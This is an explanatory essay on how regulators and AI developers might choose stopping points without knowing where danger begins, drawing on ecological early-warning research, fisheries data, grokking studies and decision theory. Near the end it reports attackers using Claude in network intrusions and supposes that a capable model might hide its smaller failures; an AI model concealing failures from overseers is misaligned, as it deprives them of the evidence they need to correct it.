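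Regulators could set such a delay without knowing where the dangerous capability threshold lies, which is a large advantage. But it would not protect against a model that is dangerous in other ways, such as by helping criminals attack computer networks, because the company could still release it immediately. Stein-Perlman ranks limits on computation first and delays second, and thinks both are much better than limiting the capability of individual models because they restrict AI research itself.

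Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk directly, if a government could run such a system well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a set level. A company could develop stronger models when it had good evidence that they were safe. It would also have a reason to choose a safer training method even if that method needed ten times as much computation, whereas a compute cap would discourage that choice.

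Their example of a limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. If the monthly risk stayed at that level and was independent from month to month, the cumulative risk would be 11% after a year and 45% after five. A lasting rule would need a much lower limit. Britain's nuclear industry uses an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, which would give a cumulative risk of about 0.05% over five years, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

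Lifland and colleagues warn that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse or mishandle these estimates because they require so much judgment. Outsiders would also struggle to check them, because companies want to keep much of the evidence from competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October 2026 assessment. Assessors could give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence, which would protect trade secrets and still let someone outside the company challenge the result.

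## How early-warning signals are supposed to work

Whichever quantity regulators cap, they have to set the cap without knowing where danger begins. They could avoid this problem if something measurable changed in a recognisable way as danger approached. In a 2009 paper in *Nature*, the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems do fluctuate differently before an abrupt shift. Their examples included lakes, fish stocks, financial markets and epileptic seizures.

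### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of pressure at which a slight increase causes a system's internal feedbacks to move it to a very different state. The lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter (2016), in *Early Warnings of Big Changes in Ecosystems*, pictures the system as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. As the pressure grows, the valley becomes shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into another one. This disappearance is one kind of what mathematicians call a bifurcation, a point where a gradual change in conditions alters the number or type of a system's resting states.

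The earlier example of an invented fish stock with depensation, which breeds poorly when it is small, shows how this happens.

When boats fish harder, fewer recruits live long enough to breed, so it takes more recruits to replace each thousand tonnes of spawners. Recruitment exactly matches the number required at two stock sizes. The stock returns to the larger size after a small disturbance, but if it falls below the smaller one, it collapses.

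| Recruits needed per thousand tonnes | Stable size (tonnes) | Collapse point (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 187,000 | 13,400 |
| 1.5 million | 111,000 | 22,600 |
| 1.9 million | 69,000 | 36,200 |
| 2.0 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The two sizes meet at 2.0 million recruits, the bifurcation point. If the stock needs more recruits than that, it shrinks whatever its size. Reducing fishing slightly may not bring it back, because by then the stock may be below the collapse point for the lower fishing rate too.

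Recovery slows before the two sizes meet, an effect called critical slowing down. Suppose a bad year kills 10% of the fish. In the first row of the table, the survivors produce 9% more recruits than it takes to replace them, and this surplus rebuilds the stock. In the third row the surplus is only 3%, so rebuilding takes longer. In the last row the survivors produce too few recruits to replace themselves, so the stock never recovers.

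### The mathematics, and how much data it needs

Let x(t) be the difference between a stock's size in year t and its normal size. For small disturbances, a simple model is:

x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of one year's difference that remains the next year, and the noise stands for new shocks, such as a good or bad year for young fish. If the stock recovers at a rate λ per year, then φ = e^(−λ), so φ rises towards 1 as λ falls towards zero.

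As φ rises, each year's value becomes more like the last one. Statisticians call this similarity autocorrelation, and in this model the autocorrelation from one year to the next is φ itself. The swings also grow, because new shocks arrive before the stock has recovered from the old ones. If V is the variance of x and s² is the variance of the noise, each year's variance consists of what remains from the year before plus the new noise, so V = φ²V + s². Rearranging gives:

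V = s² / (1 − φ²)

| Recovery rate λ | φ | Time to recover halfway | Variance, if s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 8 months | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 17 months | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.5 years | 3.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 7 years | 5.52 |

When the recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows nearly fivefold.

Most of this change comes late. At the type of tipping point in the fish example, where a stable size and a collapse point merge, λ is roughly proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. If λ starts at 1.0, it is still 0.5 when the system has covered three-quarters of the distance to the tipping point, and it reaches 0.1 only at 99%.

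Changes of this size are hard to detect in a short record. With n observations, the standard error of φ is about √((1 − φ²)/n). For 30 yearly observations and a true φ of 0.37, the standard error is 0.17, so scientists could easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.04 to 0.70. Suppose the recovery rate then halves, which raises φ by 0.24, and they collect another 30 years of data. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is 0.22, so they could not tell the rise from chance, even though the stock is three-quarters of the way to its tipping point.

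A rise in φ to 0.90 would usually stand out, but only if the stock spent 30 years that close to collapse without collapsing. Short records also bias estimates of φ downward, so with 30 observations, a true value of 0.90 gives an average estimate of about 0.78.

Measuring more often helps only up to a point. When λ is 1.0, yearly observations over 30 years estimate it with a standard error of about 0.46. Continuous measurement could reduce that only to about 0.26, because 30 years contains a limited number of disturbances and recoveries. Fast systems are therefore much easier to study than slow ones, since a lake's algae can go through as many recoveries in a summer as a cod stock does in a century.

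### When the theory applies

The theory needs several conditions to hold at once:

- The system is close to a resting state that loses its stability gradually.
- The pressure on it changes slowly compared with the time it takes to recover.
- Outside shocks stay small and about equally strong. If the weather becomes more variable, fish numbers will too, even when no tipping point is near.
- Scientists measure something that actually slows down. A system can have many parts, and some may barely react.
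- The measurements are accurate and cover many recovery times. If measurement error adds as much variance as the real changes do, a φ of 0.90 looks like 0.45.

A system with a tipping point can change abruptly without first becoming slower to recover from small disturbances. A large external shock can push it into a different state. A marine heatwave like the one before the Bering Sea snow crab collapse could do this to a population that had always recovered quickly from ordinary bad years.

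Ordinary variation can have the same effect. Suppose a stock's yearly swings follow a normal curve and its collapse point is three standard deviations below its usual size. The stock then has about a 1 in 740 chance of falling below that point in any one year. A run of ordinary bad years could eventually push it that low, even if its recovery rate never changed.

Fishing pressure can also rise too fast for scientists to detect the warning signs. If a stock takes seven years to recover halfway from a disturbance and a growing fleet pushes it past its tipping point in two, scientists have almost no time to observe the slower recovery, and their statistics still come mainly from years when the stock was healthy.

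Some dangerous levels, probably including the one at which AI could help inexperienced attackers do serious harm, are not tipping points. The theory gives no reason to expect a statistical change there, so a developer could not treat the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

### Adding predators to Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake lie next to each other in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, separated by an earth dike. In 2008 Peter Lake contained mainly small fish, while Paul Lake was full of adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. Carpenter and his collaborators set out to push Peter Lake slowly into the same state as Paul Lake and see whether its fluctuations changed on the way.

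The researchers expected the bass to affect the whole food chain. Small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. With more bass, the small fish would hide near the shore or be eaten, larger zooplankton would multiply, and the amount of algae would swing up and down before settling. A computer model of the lake predicted the statistical signals.

The team started with about 39 adult bass in Peter Lake. They added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. The bass bred in 2009, and by late August the lake held almost 1,300 young bass. The team left Paul Lake alone as a reference, because any change due to the weather should have appeared in both lakes.

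Each summer from 2008 to 2010, the researchers checked dozens of fish traps every day, netted zooplankton and took water samples. They measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, once a day by hand and every five minutes with floating sensors. For each day, they calculated the variance and recovery rate of the daily chlorophyll values over the previous 28 days. Using periods shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results.

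*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports that the variance in Peter Lake was high for most of summer 2009 and early in summer 2010. The recovery rate was close to zero for much of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. Neither signal appeared in Paul Lake. By mid-August 2010, small fish were about as scarce in Peter Lake as in Paul Lake, and the two lakes had similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. The signals had therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

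Paul Lake is an imperfect comparison because it already had the food web that Peter Lake was moving towards, and lakes with that food web might be steadier. This is unlikely to explain the result, though, because Peter Lake's chlorophyll had been slightly less variable than Paul Lake's in the three years before the experiment.

The timing is less encouraging for anyone who wants to stop just short of a threshold. The signals became clear in July 2009, well before the shift was complete, but by then the food web was already changing and the team had added 27 of the 42 bass. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have returned the lake to its earlier state.

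### Stopping on an alarm

The next experiments used nutrients to try to cause algal blooms, which are easier to produce and measure than a change in fish. The location of the limit was again uncertain. According to *Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data*, researchers added nutrients to whole lakes in five different years, and the results ranged from no bloom to substantial blooms, depending on conditions. A fixed limit on nutrients could therefore be much too strict in one year and too loose in another.

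The team first tested whether they could detect a bloom in advance. They added nitrogen and phosphorus every day to Peter Lake and to Tuesday Lake, which has darker water, and left Paul Lake alone. Sensors again took readings every five minutes. The team calculated the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and autocorrelation over 28-day windows, and counted it as a signal when either measure was more than two standard deviations above its value in Paul Lake.

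*Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports that Peter Lake had a bloom of cyanobacteria, which can be toxic, after 70 days. Autocorrelation and standard deviation had both risen more than 55 days before the bloom. Tuesday Lake had no such bloom, and the researchers count this as a second correct forecast. But autocorrelation there rose about 14 days after they began adding nutrients, which on its own would have been a false alarm. The forecast was correct only because they also looked at the standard deviation, which did not rise until day 80.

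The signals in Peter Lake also appeared within about 15 days of the first nutrient addition. Signals that early may show that something has started to disturb the lake, but not how close the tipping point is. In the 2014 season, according to Carpenter, the warning came later, 20 to perhaps 40 days before the bloom.

In 2015 the team tested whether they could stop in time. They gradually enriched Peter Lake until the alarms met a preset rule, enriched another lake throughout, and left Paul Lake unenriched. Months beforehand, they had written down what would count as an alarm and programmed it into the computer so that they could not reinterpret the data later. The rule required alarms in both chlorophyll and phycocyanin, a pigment specific to cyanobacteria. The computer updated the statistics daily and texted and emailed the researchers when an alarm went off.

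Most of the alarms began around 9 June, and by 25 June they had met the rule. The team stopped adding nutrients on 29 June, when Peter Lake was already turning green. Phycocyanin began to fall the next day. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) reports that the pigments, oxygen and acidity in Peter Lake soon became similar to those in the lake without added nutrients, while the continuously enriched lake had a large bloom. Michael Pace, the study's leader, said the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom, according to the University of Virginia.

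### What made the reversal possible

The researchers controlled the nutrients that were pushing the lake towards a bloom, and they could stop adding them entirely within a day. They had added them in small daily doses, which gave the statistics time to change before the lake tipped. Because algae grow and die within days, 28 days of readings covered many disturbances and recoveries, and the lake responded almost at once when the nutrients stopped.

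The team also knew which pigments to measure, because they had studied these lakes for decades and had modelled the bloom before producing it. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, says that this knowledge and the reference lakes greatly helped the method work. Carpenter estimated that the experiment took eight people several years and probably cost a million dollars.

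There was little reason to ignore the alarm, since no one earned money from adding nutrients and no rival was adding them to the same lake. To save an ordinary lake, a government would have to persuade farmers to use less fertiliser, and phosphorus stored in the mud could keep feeding algal blooms for years. An AI developer can stop its own training quickly, but it has no untouched copy of the AI industry for comparison, and it does not know which measurement would slow down before a dangerous ability appeared.

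The experiment did not compare stopping on the signal with stopping after a full bloom, so nobody knows whether Peter Lake would have recovered just as well after a later stop. Algae deprived of nutrients tend to decline whether or not a tipping point is near. A much simpler rule, such as stopping when the water reached a certain shade of green, might also have worked. The team did show that it could write a stopping rule in advance, receive the alarm and act on it in time to prevent a large bloom.

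Acting when any one of several signals goes off makes a warning more likely, but also makes false alarms more likely. If four independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%.

*Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) found that differences between parts of a lake also changed before a bloom, which would let researchers use occasional maps instead of constant readings. A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, did not support this. Autocorrelation and two measures of variation across the lake gave little or no advance warning, although the standard deviation over time gave warning in most of the quantities measured.

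Even the standard deviation was far from conclusive. Its alarms were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. If a lake were heading for a bloom one-tenth of the time, only 22% to 48% of alarms would be genuine. A lake manager might accept several unnecessary pauses to prevent one bloom, but each pause would cost a company training a frontier model much more.

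Carpenter warned that his team had worked in nearly ideal conditions and did not know whether the method would work elsewhere. He thought it wiser to protect a lake's ability to recover, for example by keeping excess nutrients out, because by the time a signal appears the lake has already lost much of that ability.

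## Whether early-warning signals work in practice

Other researchers have tested the statistics from the lake experiments on ordinary monitoring records from systems where nobody controlled the pressure or stopped it in response to a warning. In most of these tests, the signals did little better than chance.

### Records from lakes and the North Sea

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators on favourable cases. They took five well-studied lakes that had shifted suddenly and used expert knowledge to choose what to examine in each, such as water clarity or the amount of algae. This gave them 16 series of measurements from before a shift. For each series, they calculated four indicators, including variance and autocorrelation, and checked whether each indicator moved in the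 predicted direction.

In 14 of the 16 series, at least one indicator moved in the expected direction before the shift, sometimes years ahead. But if four independent indicators drifted at random, each would move in that direction half the time, and at least one would do so in 15 of 16 series on average. Individually, the indicators were right in 56% of the 64 tests. Only three of the 64 trends stood out in more than half of the comparisons with simulated data in which no shift was coming.

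All five lakes had shifted, so the study could not show how often the signals appear in lakes that don't shift. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, used 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 39 years on average, and most had no marked change. The researchers looked for turning points, where a population started or stopped growing or shrinking, and counted a rise in variance as a correct warning if a turning point followed within ten years.

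Even with this generous allowance, variance gave a correct warning in only 16 of 170 cases (9%). Another 53% were false alarms, and 38% were turning points with no warning. Variance therefore gave warning of about 20% of the turning points, and about 15% of its warnings were correct. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with correct warnings in 19 of 152 cases (12.5%).

A defender of the theory could object that many of these turning points were not tipping points. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) therefore first classified the changes in plankton records from nine lakes. To count as a tipping point, a change had to be sudden, follow a small change in conditions, separate two distinct states, and show signs that the lake would not return by the same path. Only four groups of plankton, each in a different lake, showed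 such a change. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) similarly cites a large analysis of field data that rarely detected thresholds. The signals may often fail because the tipping points they are meant to precede are uncommon.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals on 44 time series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whatever way worked best on the first group, so the results are close to a best case. The most successful method combined several types of plankton and updated its statistics as new data came in. It classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly records correctly, but the uncertainty range for each figure included 50%, the score expected from guessing.

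### Machine-learning detectors

A neural network might find patterns that simple statistics miss. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called EWSNet, which its developers had trained to recognise approaching transitions. On monthly data it detected 92% of the tipping points but also raised false alarms in 80% of the other series. At those rates about 17% of its alarms would be right, compared with the 15% of all series that were heading for a tipping point, so an alarm added almost no information. A version trained on rescaled data detected only 12% of the tipping points and raised false alarms in 23% of the other series.

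The network's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, which the researchers had not done. Tuning might well improve it, but requires realistic training data for each one. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether a tuned detector would reveal anything that a good model of the lake could not. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine-learning detectors succeed on artificial data, but that researchers have barely tried them on real data.

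### Exploited fish stocks

Litzow, Mueter and Urban (2013), in *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska*, examined 14 crustacean fisheries, 12 of which had collapsed. They measured how much catches differed between areas of the sea. The differences grew before the collapses, but the trend was statistically significant in only four of the 12. When the researchers pooled the fisheries, they could detect the increase one to four years ahead. Pooling shows that the pattern is real, but the manager of a single fishery can't wait for data from eleven other collapses. The two fisheries that had not collapsed are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

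The catches remained unusually variable after the collapses, which the theory does not predict. Litzow and colleagues think fishing was the more likely cause. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes this as a general problem, because fishing makes stocks more variable whether or not they are near a tipping point. The review found no marine study in which researchers had set alarm levels in advance, used them to make decisions and then compared the warnings with what happened.

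The signals also depend on the species. Pink salmon populations become more variable and more autocorrelated near the critical point, according to the University of Georgia's *Phase transitions in salmon population dynamics*. Martin Krkosek and John Drake, who did the underlying study, found that the signals could be hidden in sockeye salmon. Sockeye born in the same year mature at different ages, which smooths out the effect of a bad year.

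The largest recent test looked for a different kind of warning. Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026), in *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, calculated how much each of 315 stocks produced each year:

productivity = next year's biomass − this year's biomass + catch

A stock that falls from 500,000 to 480,000 tonnes while boats take 100,000 tonnes has produced 80,000 tonnes. In 42 stocks, productivity dropped abruptly and stayed low. Eleven of these stocks later collapsed, meaning their biomass stayed below 25% of its average for at least two years. In most of the eleven, the drop came 4 to 12 years before the collapse.

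About 23% of the stocks that collapsed had such a drop in productivity, compared with 12% of those that did not. These figures imply that a stock's chance of collapse was about 26% if its productivity had dropped and 14% if it had not. The signal is useful, but more than three-quarters of the collapses came without it. Pélissié and colleagues also identified the drops in hindsight, and ignored any in the last five years of a record as too uncertain. A manager who had to wait five years to confirm a drop would lose much of the warning time, and sometimes all of it. The study does not estimate how long confirmation would take in practice.

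Measuring fishing pressure directly may not work much better. *Life-history-specific thresholds for the Fishing Mortality Index*, a preprint by Caprazli, an independent researcher, tested an index that flags stocks whose fishing mortality has reached 1.25 times their natural mortality. The index flagged 82 of 92 collapsed stocks, but only 60 (65%) before they collapsed. It also gave false alarms for 71 of 117 healthy stocks (61%).

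| Signal | Events it caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (Burthe and colleagues) | 20% | 15% |
| Autocorrelation (Burthe and colleagues) | 24% | 21% |
| Neural network, monthly data (O’Brien and colleagues) | 92% | 17% |
| Same, trained on rescaled data (O’Brien and colleagues) | 12% | 9% |
| Drop in productivity (Pélissié and colleagues) | 23% | 26% |

The events differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

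### Why studying known collapses is misleading

Many encouraging studies started with a known collapse and looked back for signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used a simulation to show what can go wrong with this approach. The simulated population bred poorly when it was small, like the fish stock with depensation. Because its living conditions never changed, it was not approaching a tipping point, but a run of bad luck occasionally took it below its collapse point. The researchers collected 266 of these chance collapses and calculated the variance and autocorrelation just before each one.

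Variance and autocorrelation were both more likely to rise in simulated populations selected because they had collapsed than in unselected ones. A population collapses by chance only if it has several bad periods in quick succession. The resulting low values are similar to each other, which raises autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises variance. These increases therefore looked like signs of slowing recovery, even though recovery was not slowing.

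The paper's title refers to a mistake in a California trial, which led the state's Supreme Court to overturn the conviction in 1968. The prosecution argued that a random person was extremely unlikely to match the culprit's description, and treated this as proof that the matching defendant was guilty. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Similarly, a chance collapse is very unlikely in any one population, but chance collapses may be common among the cases that scientists choose to study.

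Boettiger and Hastings argue that these alarms were false even though every one of the populations did collapse, because at the moment of the alarm such a population is still more likely to recover than to collapse. Many others will have had the same run of bad luck and recovered, but a study that includes only collapses leaves them out.

A stricter method, which tested specifically for the approach to one type of tipping point, gave no false alarms in the 266 cases. Experiments such as those at Peter Lake also avoid the problem, because researchers choose their lakes before they know the outcome.

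### How much an alarm reveals

Even a fairly good signal gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of systems are near a shift, and a signal catches 70% of them but also goes off in 20% of the others. Among 1,000 systems:

- 50 are near a shift, and the signal goes off in 35 of them.
- 950 are not, and the signal goes off in 190 of them.

Only 35 of the 225 alarms, or about 16%, are right. With the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4% for most alarms to be right.

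Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but they then get less notice. In an experiment reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive setting gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but it also gave a false alarm in more than half of the tests for them. A stricter setting cut false alarms to about 10% and still caught up to 65% of the collapses. If 5% of systems were near collapse, about a quarter of the alarms at the stricter setting would be correct.

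Early-warning signals also give false alarms in financial markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that prices became more variable before every known crash it examined, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed.

It can still make sense to act on an alarm that is right 16% of the time. If stopping reliably prevents the shift, it is worthwhile whenever the shift would do more than about 6.4 times as much harm as stopping. A catastrophe caused by AI would easily meet that condition. But a developer would check many times. With a 20% false-alarm rate and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 89%. A company that had already stopped for two false alarms would be under pressure to ignore a third alarm.

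### Dates for climate tipping points

Climate scientists have tried to go further and predict when a system will tip. An early paper, *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), describes an "excellent prediction" of a shift to a colder climate about 34 million years ago, based on sediment from the Pacific. The scientists already knew the shift had happened, though, so this did not test whether they could predict one.

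In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen applied a similar idea to the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. From sea surface temperatures since 1870, they estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other ways of inferring its strength, and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065 (*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, 2024).

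They identified three main causes. The method assumes a particular kind of tipping point and a steady rise in pressure. Direct measurements of the current cover too few years, so scientists infer its past strength from surface temperatures. Those temperature records also have gaps, and how scientists fill them can change the variance and autocorrelation. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) also questions the assumption about the kind of tipping point, and adds that some collapses in climate models may be temporary responses.

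The dates vary so much because a small error in the measured recovery rate can change them by centuries. If pressure rises steadily towards this type of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly and reaches zero at the tipping point. If the square has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 in a century, it will reach zero in another 400 years at that pace. But if its true present value is 0.7, it will reach zero in 233 years, and if it is 0.9, in 900 years.

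Supporters reply that the signals can still rank systems by fragility. Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 *Nature* paper, told Wageningen University's magazine Resource (2017) that no one can ever predict a shift because chance plays a part. But he said it was possible to measure whether a system was losing vitality, and that his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals.

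This is a reasonable defence. In the example above, 16% of the systems with an alarm are near a shift, compared with 2% of those without one. If a government had 1,000 lakes and could protect only 225, it would reach 35 of the 50 lakes near a shift by choosing those with alarms, but only about 11 by choosing at random. An AI developer instead needs to know when to stop developing one system, and it could know that its model is riskier than a rival's without knowing whether the next training run is safe.

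### Sudden changes during AI training

Developers have little reason to rely on variance or autocorrelation as warnings, because nobody has established that anything slows down as an AI model approaches a dangerous capability. They also change the training data and step size during a run, which can alter both measures even when no new ability appears. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show these signals but have no abrupt transitions.

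More specific signs may give earlier warning. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* reports that behaviour changed about two generations before the populations collapsed, while variability in population size rose only about one generation before.

AI researchers have found something similar in small models. A model may memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time and then quickly learn the general rule, a pattern called grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a small model that learned a form of clock arithmetic. Its performance on new problems improved sharply after about 9,400 passes through the training data. When they examined its internal calculations, they found that the mechanism for solving the problems had been developing since about pass 1,400, so measuring it would have given about 8,000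 passes of warning.

But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analyzed the internals of the finished model. To get the same warning about an ability to plan cyberattacks, a developer would need to know what the mechanism behind that ability looked like before any model had it.

Pascal Notsawo and colleagues proposed a more general signal in 2023. They found that certain oscillations in the loss early in training indicated whether a small model would grok much later. They tested the signal on simple mathematical tasks, so it is unclear whether it applies to large language models.

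Larger models also change abruptly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that, early in training, language models suddenly become better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This happens when the models form components that continue repeated patterns, and it leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. The bump appears during the change, so it helps researchers identify the change but doesn't warn them in advance.

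### Forecasts from weaker models and small samples

Fine-tuning is one way to look for an ability before a model shows it unaided. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would. The more training examples they used, the less capable a model had to be to show the ability. They fitted a curve to this relationship and used it to estimate how capable a model would have to be to do the task without the extra training.

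This method addresses a weakness of ordinary score forecasts, which need models that already do better than chance. Snell and colleagues tested it on four standard benchmarks and in some cases could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, or less than four months if progress is twice as fast.

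A few months' warning would be enough to prepare safeguards or cancel a training run, but a method that provides it only "in some cases" is not reliable enough for a stopping rule. The method also needs good examples of the task. A company could probably assemble these for known kinds of cyberattack, but not for a weapon that nobody has yet designed. The company would also have to protect the fine-tuned models, since they might themselves be dangerous.

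A different method forecasts how a model will behave when far more people use it. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each prompt in a set would produce a particular harmful response. Researchers can often calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even when no test produces the response. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set rises predictably as the set grows.

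In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁹ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance, and the riskiest of a million has about a 1 in 60 chance. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts would probably never see the dangerous answer, but could expect users to get it.

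Jones and colleagues successfully forecast bad responses, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts are useful before a release, but they apply only to a model that already exists and don't show what the next model will be able to do. Attackers searching for a bad response could also find one sooner than forecast.

None of these methods has been shown to give usable warning of a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning weaker models comes closest, because it forecasts abilities that a model does not yet have. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 in response to preliminary evidence about a model it had already built.

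A fair test would fix the alarm rule in advance and apply it both to abilities that appeared and to some that never did. Testing only abilities that appeared would repeat the mistake of studying only known collapses. The test would also have to be large, because if a method correctly forecast seven of ten new abilities, its true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Incidents as warnings

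An incident, unlike an early-warning signal, shows that a danger has already arrived. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude had done an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions had succeeded. The report helped defenders prepare for similar attacks, but by then people were already using the model this way.

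Small incidents can warn of larger ones if both have the same causes. To detect a trend, developers have to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use, much as fisheries scientists divide the catch by the hours fished. If a model causes 4 incidents in 1 billion conversations one year and 20 in 10 billion the next, the number of incidents has risen fivefold but the rate has halved.

A lack of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than an incident is of danger. A model capable enough to cause serious harm might also be good at hiding its smaller failures, and some attacks go unnoticed for months.

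AI incidents also leave less time to respond than some warnings in fisheries do. Cod take years to mature, so managers can have several years to reduce fishing after a generation of northern cod fails before the loss affects the spawning stock. But other attackers can start using an AI model the same day one group discovers that it can help them break into computer networks.

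## Choosing a stopping point when the line is unknown

A developer with no reliable warning has to choose its stopping point based on a guess about where danger begins. Economists have studied similar choices since at least 1976, when Murray Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. In many of their models, a decision-maker gains by advancing and finds the line only by crossing it. The best stopping point then depends on how the gains compare with the loss from crossing the line, and it is rarely just short of the line.

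### One line and one gamble

Suppose a developer can advance to any level s from 0 to 1, and the line is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Stopping at s without crossing the line yields a benefit of s. Crossing the line eliminates that benefit and causes an additional loss of L. If L is 0.5, the additional loss is half the benefit of reaching level 1 safely.

The chance of crossing on the way to s is s itself, so the expected value is:

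V = (1 − s) × s − s × L

As s rises, V changes at the rate 1 − 2s − L, which is zero at the best stopping point:

s = (1 − L) / 2

If L is 0.2, the best stopping point is 0.4, where the developer accepts a 40% chance of crossing the line for an expected gain of 0.16. If L is 0.5, the best stopping point is 0.25. If L is 1 or more, the developer does best not to advance.

A developer that could see the line would stop just before it and gain 0.5 on average, without risk. When L is 0.2, not seeing the line reduces that gain by about two-thirds. Even a developer that has safely reached 0.4 is, on average, still 0.3 short of the line.

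ICES first caps the risk of crossing the line at 5%, then calculates the buffer from that limit. A developer that only maximises expected value has no such limit, so it can knowingly choose a 40% risk.

### Why small steps do not help

Advancing in small steps and checking after each one carries the same risk as a single leap to the same point. A developer that goes to 0.2 has an 80% chance of surviving. If it does, the line must lie in the remaining 0.8, so the step from 0.2 to 0.4 has a 75% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives 60%, which is also the chance of surviving a single leap to 0.4. Surviving a step shows only that the line is further on, and the best place to stop is still 0.4.

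Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, proves a more general version for people who share a reservoir that saltwater will ruin if they draw too much water. He compares the problem to blowing up a balloon, which gives no sign of how close it is to bursting. The best plan is to increase use once, at the start, or never, because dividing an increase into smaller steps doesn't lower the total risk and people prefer to have the gains sooner. The more water they already know they can use safely, the smaller the increase worth making, because they have more to lose.

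This result assumes that it doesn't matter how far past the line one lands. Suppose instead that crossing does extra harm equal to the overshoot. A single leap to 0.4 then adds an expected harm of 0.08, which halves the expected gain. Four steps of 0.1 add only 0.02, as long as the developer notices a crossing before taking the next step. Small steps therefore limit harms that grow gradually, such as a model's help for inexperienced attackers, but they offer no protection if the first crossing is already fatal.

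### When standing still is best

With no risk of crossing a line, a planner has one best pollution level and moves towards it from any starting point. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, showed that when the line's location is unknown, there is instead an interval of pollution levels at which the planner should stay put. A planner who starts outside the interval should move to its nearest end.

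In the example with L at 0.2, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1. A developer at 0.3 should go on to 0.4. One that has reached 0.7 should stay there, although it took a bigger risk to get there than it should have. Going back would give up benefits without making it any safer, because it passed through the lower levels without crossing the threshold. Two developers with the same beliefs and values can therefore be right to stop at different levels.

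Tsur and Zemel point out in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* that a planner who stops in time never finds out whether the stopping point was safe by a wide or narrow margin. Critics can always argue that the planner stopped too early, and the planner will have no evidence to answer them.

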